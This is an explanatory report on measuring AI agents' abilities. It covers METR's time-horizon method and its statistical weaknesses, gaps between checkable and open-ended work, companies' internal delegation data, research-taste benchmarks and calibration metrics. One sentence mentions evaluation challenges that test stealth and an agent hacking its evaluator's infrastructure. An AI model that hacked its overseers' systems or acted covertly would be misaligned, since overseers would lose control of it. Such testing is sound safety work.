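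Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

### GPT-5 on an eight-hour task

METR's first estimate for GPT-5, in August 2025, was 137 minutes at 50% success. The horizon at 80% was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Both figures are now of historical interest only, but they are enough to reconstruct the whole curve. For p = 0.8, the term 1/p − 1 is one quarter, so

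25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/b)

which gives b = ln 4 / ln(137/25), or about 0.81. An eight-hour task takes 480 minutes, and (480/137)^0.81 is about 2.8. The predicted success rate is 1/3.8, or about 26%. So an agent with a horizon of little more than two hours should still finish a quarter of the tasks that take a person a full working day, and it should fail a fifth of the tasks that take 25 minutes.

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time that a task contains. This is the step-accuracy formula from the planning experiments with minutes in place of steps. Each additional stretch of length h halves the chance of success:

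success = 0.5^(t/h)

Ord's model has no separate number for steepness, so the 50% horizon fixes everything else. For GPT-5 it gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes instead of 25. The two models differ most on long tasks:

| Human time for the task | Success on METR's curve | Success at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 74% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
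| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |
| 40 hours | 9% | under 0.001% |

The gap between 25 and 44 minutes is weak evidence against Ord, because METR's 80% horizons are sensitive to the shape of the curve. Barry (2026), in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, found that other reasonable curves raise these horizons by up to 100% for recent models, which would more than close the gap.

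A 50% success rate mostly doesn't mean that an AI has an even chance of completing each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. An AI's attempts at a given task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if repeated runs were independent.

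A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce METR's curve even if the failure rate within every task is constant, as Ord's model assumes. Suppose some tasks have a low failure rate per minute and others a high one. Among long tasks, nearly all the successes come from those with low rates, so the average success rate falls more slowly with task length than it would if every task had the same failure rate. If the failure rates follow an exponential distribution, the average success rate is exactly 1/(1 + t/h), which is METR's curve with b = 1.

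A horizon curve alone therefore can't show whether an agent becomes more or less error-prone as it works. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) tries to learn more from the repeated runs in METR's data, but it has to assume that difficulty varies as much among long tasks as among short ones. It also lists five things that could bias the result, including errors in the human completion times.

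### Common misreadings

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a task takes a person, not the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

An agent's time horizon varies with the type of work, so an agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do two hours of anybody's work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of between 50 and 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software. According to Kwa, horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

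Time horizons may not make sense for every collection of software tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from freelance jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. Price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, and Kwa doesn't know why it didn't predict success.

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks also come with complete instructions, involve nobody else and can be scored by a program. The people METR times have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours. An engineer who has worked on the same software for years might need far less time, so an agent that matches a newcomer may not be much help to that engineer.

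Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. The formula gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds, but that figure isn't trustworthy. Kwa estimates that measuring it properly would require around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless, because if 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

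### Running out of difficult tasks

By early 2026 the leading models could solve most of METR's tasks at least some of the time. This saturation makes time horizon estimates very uncertain, because there are few failures on long tasks to show the length at which success rates drop. An ordinary percentage score would instead level off near 100.

METR calculates its uncertainty by bootstrapping. It draws families of tasks at random, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within those families and attempts at each task in the same way. It fits the curve to the resampled data and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons forms the interval. When a model fails only a handful of tasks, some draws include hardly any of those failures and produce very long horizons.

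In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The same models got new horizons, shown here in minutes with 95% intervals:

| Model | With 170 tasks | With 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
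| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% when it expanded its task collection, although the model was the same. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so progress looked faster, with the doubling time since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131. The larger collection considerably narrowed the interval around the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and had estimated how long the rest would take them.

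The improvement didn't last. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice as long as the longest task in the collection. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally but is impressed by the raw results. Of 19 software engineering tasks that METR expected to take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

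Barry shows that the estimate can behave oddly near the end of the range. In one check, Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. METR's curve puts the chance of failure on very easy tasks close to zero, so a few careless mistakes there make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. Removing those mistakes made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

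A few tasks could also change the result a lot. When Barry left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to seven hours and 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench, five AI research problems in which the goal is to optimize something. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, and the model is also unusually good at other optimization problems, so its high scores probably came from skill rather than from having seen the answers.

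In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. No task was longer than 30 hours, and METR had human completion times for very few of the long ones, so it had little basis for distinguishing a model that could finish 20-hour tasks from one that could finish 60-hour tasks.

### The November 2026 update

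In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended the range of task lengths to 200 hours. They estimate that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months.

That is about half the seven-month doubling time in the original paper, but it isn't clear evidence of a further acceleration, because it lies between METR's January estimates of about 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024. The interval is also wider than it looks, because doublings compound. A doubling time of 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten in a year, compared with about five for 4.9 months and about 50 for 2.1 months.

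Timing people on tasks this long is nearly impractical. Two hundred hours is five full working weeks, so four attempts at a single task would take 20 weeks of skilled labour. Expert estimates are far cheaper but rough. Barry compared METR's earlier estimates with actual times and calculated that 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. With errors of that size, a task estimated at 200 hours could take anywhere from 50 to 800 hours.

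Measured times are also noisy. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of the true length, though combining several attempts reduces the error. The noise inflates the horizons of the best models, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those with overestimated lengths. Barry's rough correction would have lowered the leading models' horizons by about 30% in March, but the data were consistent with any reduction from zero to 60%.

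### Human time as a unit of difficulty

Most benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that a small increase in a score could reflect a large gain in ability, or a large increase a small gain. Measuring tasks by how long they take people seems to avoid this problem, since everybody understands what it means for a task to take twice as long. This works only if tasks that take people twice as long are also harder for an AI by a consistent amount.

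METR's curve assumes that it is. Written in terms of the odds of success, the curve becomes

ln(odds of success) = b × (ln h − ln t)

which is a straight line in the logarithm of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 makes a task harder by exactly as much as going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together, from which students got which questions right. They replaced the straight line with a curve, the same for every AI, that could bend but never go down. The resulting curve is close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model can therefore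 go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small improvement, while the next tenfold increase requires a much larger improvement.

A flexible curve always fits the data it was made from at least as well as a straight line, so the two should be compared on new data. Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out about a fifth of the task families, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the results on the missing ones. Their estimates were better than the straight line's on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the different curves nearly coincide. The flat region therefore changes the history of AI progress more than the current ranking, and it makes some of the growth around GPT-4 in METR's chart look less impressive.

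Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each AI an ability score without converting anything to minutes. Oddly, after simple rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. METR's horizons may therefore be a good measure of general ability on these tasks, but a worse measure of how long a task, in minutes, an AI can finish.

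The line may not stay straight beyond 30 hours. If it has another flat region between, say, 50 and 200 hours, models could cross that range quickly without improving much, and METR's standard curve wouldn't show this.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how errors in the human times affect the results. METR treats the length of each task as an exact number, although it comes from a few people, or from an estimate when nobody succeeded. Accounting for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by between 28% and 47%. A systematic error as big as the typical difference between one person and another had the largest effect, moving the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

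If every task really takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, but the time from one doubling to the next stays the same. An error of a factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, so at one doubling every 3.6 months it shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months. That is a minor problem for someone forecasting when agents will handle month-long tasks, but a factor of 2.3 could easily change a decision about whether to give an agent a particular ten-hour job.

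Errors that grow with the length of the task are more serious. Suppose the leading horizon appears to rise from one hour to 16, which is four doublings, but METR has overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two. The horizon has really risen to eight hours, or three doublings, so the doubling time is a third longer than it appeared. METR may have introduced this kind of error by giving harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this. Kwa acknowledges a similar worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025 because most long tasks had no human times. The November tasks are longer still, so the doubling time of 3.6 months is probably more exposed to this problem than the original estimate of seven months.

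### Whether length measures planning

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025), which presented the time horizon, argues that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with a lack of skills or knowledge for single steps. If this is right, the horizon should mostly reflect how well agents plan and carry out a plan.

But long tasks also have more steps than short ones, so a model has more chances to make a mistake even with a perfect plan, as in the experiment where models only had to look up numbers and add them. They also tend to need more knowledge. A person may spend eight hours on a task because it has many interlocking parts, or because they have to learn an unfamiliar statistical method before writing twenty lines of code. The second task would be short for a model that already knows the method.

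GPT-5's results on tasks of about two hours suggest that this happens often. It could do some of them every time and others never, but if length were the main obstacle, tasks of similar length should be about equally hard. The horizons for using a computer by sight were far shorter because the models had trouble seeing what was on the screen, which has nothing to do with planning.

A long horizon is still decent evidence of some planning ability. An agent probably couldn't debug a complicated system, in a task that would take a person 12 hours, without keeping track of what it has tried and changing its approach when something fails. A short horizon is much weaker evidence that a model plans badly, since it may have many other causes.

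For tasks that would take a person more than a few weeks, length may be even less closely related to planning. Cotra observes that an hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long project divides fairly naturally, and a project that takes years is usually a collection of smaller ones. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, with some agents assigning the pieces and others doing them. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project into pieces that people could complete without understanding the whole might itself take two months.

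That division of the work is what most people mean by planning, and much of it is already done in METR's tasks because they are self-contained and well specified. A more direct test of planning would give an agent the same long job twice, once with an expert's plan and once without. Shojaee and colleagues did something like this when they gave models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi and saw almost no improvement. If an expert's plan made as little difference to a 100-hour software project, something other than planning would be limiting the agent.

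## Long work whose quality is hard to check

Every task behind METR's time horizons comes with a program that checks whether the agent succeeded. Much long work has no such program. A report can meet every written requirement and still be useless to the person who asked for it, and it can take a year to find out whether a research direction was good. If agents do worse on such work than on checkable tasks of the same length, employers who rely on time horizons will expect too much of the agents.

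### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

In METR's *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and METR scored its code in two ways. For the automatic score, a program ran tests that human developers had written for those tasks. For the holistic score, people read the code and judged whether the project could accept it without changes.

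Claude's code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to use. The code often lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own, was badly formatted, or was hard to maintain. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix even the code that passed, about a third of the time the whole task would have taken.

The holistic score of zero is the relevant one if nobody will look at the code next. But zero is too low if a developer will finish the job anyway, because code that works may still save more than half of the effort.

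Eighteen tasks is a small sample. An agent whose code was acceptable 15% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 18. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also an old model, so its score of zero doesn't describe current agents. The reason for the gap probably still applies, though. The tests checked whether the code worked, while a project's maintainers also care whether the next developer will understand it.

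### Asking experts to grade the work

METR's November 2026 update added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers, who do this work themselves, graded the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But METR described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

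These results are consistent only if a design can meet the bar without being useful. A design might be competent enough to pass as a researcher's work but not be one that METR would want to run. The grades also have no unit, so going from clearly below a bar to borderline above it could be a huge improvement or a modest one, and nobody can calculate a doubling time from it. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

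METR's researchers are well placed to grade this task because they would use the evaluations themselves. But they are a small group with a shared idea of what makes a good evaluation, and another organisation might have found some of the designs useful.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, which it had also included in its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) describes the dataset as more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Arguments have no answer key, so the obvious way to judge a model's ratings is to compare them with the opinions of capable people. This works while models are clearly worse than the people. But a model with better judgement than the raters would also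 disagree with them, and would score lower for it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tries to reduce this problem by keeping only cases on which experts agree. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them. The researchers could revise their scores after discussing their disagreements. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which the preference was strong. The paper estimates that a human researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

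Random guessing would agree half the time, so 60% is not much. That is about 55 of the 92 pairs, and guessing would do at least that well in roughly one test out of 25. The evidence that the model does worse than people is much stronger than the evidence that it does better than guessing. Baig and colleagues dropped the pairs that divided the experts, so their result doesn't show how models compare with researchers on close decisions, which are often the ones people want advice on.

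In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues also found that agents do somewhat worse on costlier tasks than on cheaper ones that take people equally long. A task can be expensive because it needs scarce specialists or a lot of computing, and neither is reflected in how long it takes people. If evaluators mostly choose cheap tasks to save money, the time horizons they measure will be somewhat too long for expensive work. The effect seems modest, so it can't explain the largest gaps between benchmarks and practice.

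Differences between kinds of work can be far bigger. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents could already recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a job that would take people weeks. The same agents were significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary. METR drew partly on eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking its own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. With so few tasks, and such different ones, the results can show that a weakness exists but not how large it is.

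### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's researchers delegate real work to agents every day, so the company has data on tasks that nobody designed as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finish these tasks without anyone stepping in. The first two rows below are figures reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and the other two are rough calculations from those figures.

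| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two success rates are enough to reconstruct METR's curve. The calculation assumes that every task in a group has the length at the geometric middle of the group's range, which is about 2.8 hours for one group and 5.7 hours for the other. The 50% horizon is fairly trustworthy because it is close to these lengths, but the 80% horizon is too far below them to be trustworthy. If agents had finished 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the implied 80% horizon would rise to 28 minutes, even though the agents would have done worse.

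In its September report on the same subject, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how delegated tasks had turned out, and an estimate of how long a person would need as a measure of difficulty. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This makes sense, but it probably removes many of the tasks whose quality is hard to judge. Even data from real work may therefore over-represent tasks that are easier to check.

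Counting only unassisted successes also leaves out a lot of useful work. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Under the November measure, an agent that needs one correction during a day's work has failed, even though its user may be very happy with the work.

The biggest difficulty is that researchers changed which kinds of work they delegated. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Suppose researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and the share of checks rose from 10% to 40%. Overall success would rise from 30% to 47% even if the agents had not improved.

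The actual change in the mix of tasks could have raised or lowered the measured success rates. OpenAI's September report describes a notable rise in the use of agents for monitoring runs, which would raise the rates, but also describes researchers handing over more high-level work, which would lower them. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI would have to give October's agents a sample of March's tasks to separate improvements in the agents from improvements in how researchers delegate.

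So the data are good evidence that agents now finish a much larger share of the work OpenAI's researchers give them, which is what matters to the company. They are weaker evidence of how fast the agents improved. They provide little evidence of how well agents choose what to research, because high-level planning was still a tiny share of the agents' output in August. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

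Anthropic's figures aren't comparable. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such company data contradict forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam uses a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to estimate the horizon METR would find. At 80% success, this estimate is 33 times as long as the horizon Naam calculates from OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times as long as the one for Google, which published data on its own use of agents in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very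 fast AI progress, is off by a factor of more than 110 for both companies.

Naam also compares the best AI available anywhere on September 1 with the models that staff at OpenAI and Google were using. By this method, the best AI had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, and implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Most of the difference between 33 and 133 seems to come from comparing the best available model with the models in use, so the smaller ratio is fairer. Using it also addresses much of the objection that Anthropic may just be ahead of the others.

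Critics have also questioned the choice of index. The horizons in Naam's comparison come from a conversion, not from METR's own measurements, so an error in the conversion would directly affect the ratio. If the converted horizons were three times too long, the ratio would fall from 33 to 11. This is a problem for Naam's exact numbers, but it's at least as big a problem for the forecasters who use the same conversion.

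Impossible tasks could have an even larger effect. Researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. If 10% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If success falls as steeply with task length as it did on METR's curve for GPT-5, the agent's 80% horizon then looks less than half as long as it would on possible tasks alone. If 15% are impossible, it looks between a fifth and a sixth as long. Just under 19% would be enough to produce Naam's whole factor of 33, and at 20% no agent could reach 80% overall.

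Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the tasks is impossible. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to that share, since even if 19% of the tasks were impossible, it would only fall by roughly half. The rough estimate of OpenAI's 50% horizon in October is a little over two hours, while METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. That still leaves a gap, but a much smaller one than Naam's.

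Some of the remaining gap may come from whose time is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, and Kwa, West and colleagues found that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's software. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know its code well, a task it lists at one hour might take METR's testers a whole working day. This difference and a moderate number of impossible tasks could together account for a factor of 33, even if the agents were no worse at real work than at benchmarks.

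Naam's ratio therefore doesn't show that agents fail because the work is messy and open-ended. Even so, an OpenAI researcher who wants to delegate a task and find it done four times out of five should expect that only for tasks that take minutes, not the several hours suggested by the benchmark.

### Choosing the next experiment

When people say agents lack judgement in research, they often mean taste: knowing which problems are worth working on, which experiment to run next and what its result means. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this and found that a model did better than experts.

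The benchmark has eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model draws conclusions and designs the next one. This continues for up to 40 hours of computing on an H100 (a powerful AI chip) or 120 hours of elapsed time. Every model works with the same coding agent, so none can score higher merely by being a better programmer.

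Jaffe and Sherburn define taste as efficiency in using experimental computing, so a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half as much computing has twice the expert's taste. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as these attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's run. Opus 5.5 was therefore probably better than the experts, but perhaps only slightly.

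The speed of improvement depends heavily on the measure. The leading models' efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their performance as measured by final scores on the problems doubled every 14.6 months both before and after that date.

This can happen because scores usually flatten as a researcher uses more computing. Suppose doubling the computing adds five points early in a project but only one point near the end. A two-point lead is then equivalent to about 1.3 times as much computing early on and four times as much near the end. Models whose scores improve steadily can therefore seem to make a sudden jump in efficiency once they reach the flat part of the curve. Efficiency is the natural measure for predicting how much computing a laboratory could save, but it is weak evidence that models' judgement suddenly began to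 improve faster.

TasteVal is still strong evidence against the idea that models can only run experiments that people have thought of. However, it does not test the choice of problem. Each problem also has a score, and the researcher finds out within days whether an idea helped. Someone deciding what a laboratory should study for the next two years has no such score or quick feedback.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar division in political science. Their benchmark compares models' ideas with the published work of a leading researcher. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. The published work is a demanding standard for choosing questions, since the researcher had already picked those questions from many others.

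### Whether the gap is growing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) describe a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on checkable and on open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. One plausible cause of the gap in performance is that developers can most easily train models on work that a program can score.

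Evidence that checkability is the cause is harder to find. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for the kinds of task AI is unusually good at. It used GPT-5.4 to grade METR's tasks on various properties, then checked how these related to the tasks' difficulty for AI. Simple, measurable properties explained surprisingly little. However, a program can score every one of METR's tasks, so the tasks differ little in checkability. Checkability could therefore matter a great deal overall and hardly show up in these data.

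Todd objects that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. Todd finds rapid progress on nearly every kind of task and thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, though research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Results on METR's evaluation-design task fit this view better than the idea that progress has stalled, because models went from clearly failing to borderline in a year.

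The two positions are closer than they sound. Suppose the length of task that agents can do doubles every four months for both kinds of work, but open-ended work lags checkable work by two years. When agents can do one-hour open-ended tasks, they can do 64-hour checkable ones, a gap of 63 hours. Four months later they can do two-hour open-ended tasks and 128-hour checkable ones, so the gap has doubled to 126 hours, but the lag is still two years. A lengthening lag would be evidence against Todd's view.

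OpenAI's data allow a crude comparison between real work and benchmarks. The implied 50% horizon on delegated tasks grew about 2.6-fold between March and October. If benchmark horizons doubled every 3.6 months, which is METR's central estimate, they grew about 3.9-fold in the same seven months, and real work fell further behind. If they doubled every 4.9 months, the slow end of METR's interval, they grew about 2.7-fold, and real work kept pace.

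## Measuring whether a model knows how sure to be

An agent that finishes about a third of its long tasks without help is far more useful if its user can tell which ones it finished. Checking every result to catch the failures takes time, but if the model's confidence in its work is accurate, the user can check only the doubtful parts. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often answers are right, is therefore worth measuring separately from success.

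### Three ways to find out how sure a model is

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it to state a probability with its answer, or to express its confidence in words. This works with any model, including commercial ones whose internal calculations aren't public.

A language model computes a probability for every token it might write next, so researchers can also estimate its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the tokens in its answer. Or they can ask it the same question many times and count how often its answers agree.

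These methods can disagree because they measure different things. Output probabilities depend on wording, so a model that is certain about the capital of France may divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". Repeated answers show whether a model is consistent, not whether it is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each answer looked definite, and only the disagreement between them suggested that the model was guessing. But when they asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, the model answered either two or three in each of ten attempts.

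In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) compared several ways of estimating confidence in the same answers. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on maths problems and rewarded only correct answers. Then they measured how often a right answer came with more confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On maths, stated confidence scored 0.66 and output probabilities 0.76. A separate model trained to predict whether answers were right scored 0.83. On questions unlike the training problems, the three figures fell to 0.55, 0.50 and 0.57. A model's answers and output probabilities can therefore be a better guide to whether it is right than its stated confidence, though in this case the advantage mostly disappeared on unfamiliar questions.

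The meaning of a model's stated confidence also depends on when a researcher asks for it. Before a reasoning model starts working, its confidence can only be an estimate of how often it solves similar problems. Afterwards, it can also reflect how the work went. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER* that these are two different probabilities and that researchers should train and score them separately.

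### Calibration error and the Brier score

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, conf_b is the average confidence in that bin, and acc_b is the share of its answers that are right. Suppose 50 of 200 answers fall into the bin from 80% to 90%, with an average confidence of 85%, but 60% of them are right. The bin holds a quarter of the answers, and the gap between its confidence and accuracy is 0.25, so it adds about 0.06 to the total.

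The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower scores are better, and a model's expected score is lowest when its stated confidence matches its chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the expected score is 0.24 for a stated confidence of 60%, but 0.33 for a stated confidence of 90%.

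A model can be well calibrated without its confidence being useful. Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A says 70% every time. Model B says 100% for five answers, all of them right, and 40% for the other five, of which two are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But model A's confidence doesn't show its user which answers to check, while model B's user can skip the five given at 100%. The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects this difference. Model A scores 0.21, the average of seven answers at 0.09 and three at 0.49. Model B scores 0.12, because its five certain answers add nothing to the total.

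A drawback of the Brier score is that it mixes calibration with knowledge. A model that answers every question correctly with 100% confidence gets a perfect score of zero, even though the test hasn't shown how confident it is when it is wrong.

### Fifteen models and one human tester

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) has models answer 200 private multiple-choice questions and give a probability with each answer. Some questions are about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in its bottom. Others require precise arithmetic, or a particular word from a well-known book. The last 50 are about things a model should have no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

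The researchers ran 15 models three times each, counting GPT-5 at three reasoning settings as three models. One volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute per question. The last column below, calculated from the accuracies, gives the Brier score that each would have got by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as model A does.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
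|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Two models beat the human by only 0.002, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score typically varied by 0.012 between runs, so the result is a tie. The human did better in the last column, where the volunteer's confidence cut the Brier score by about half compared with a constant guess, against 44% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well mostly because it knew more answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was no more useful than saying 69% every time.

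The human also had the lowest ECE, 0.053, compared with 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6. This difference means little with only 200 questions, because a perfectly calibrated person whose answers fell evenly into ten bins would show an ECE of about 0.07 by chance.

Among comparable models, the newer one did better every time. Claude Opus improved from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103 over three versions, Claude Sonnet from 0.251 to 0.183 to 0.145, and Google's Pro models from 0.213 to 0.103. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that newer models are not always better calibrated, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last despite being one of the newest. But Flash-Lite is also a small, cheap model, so its size seems a better explanation for its result than its age.

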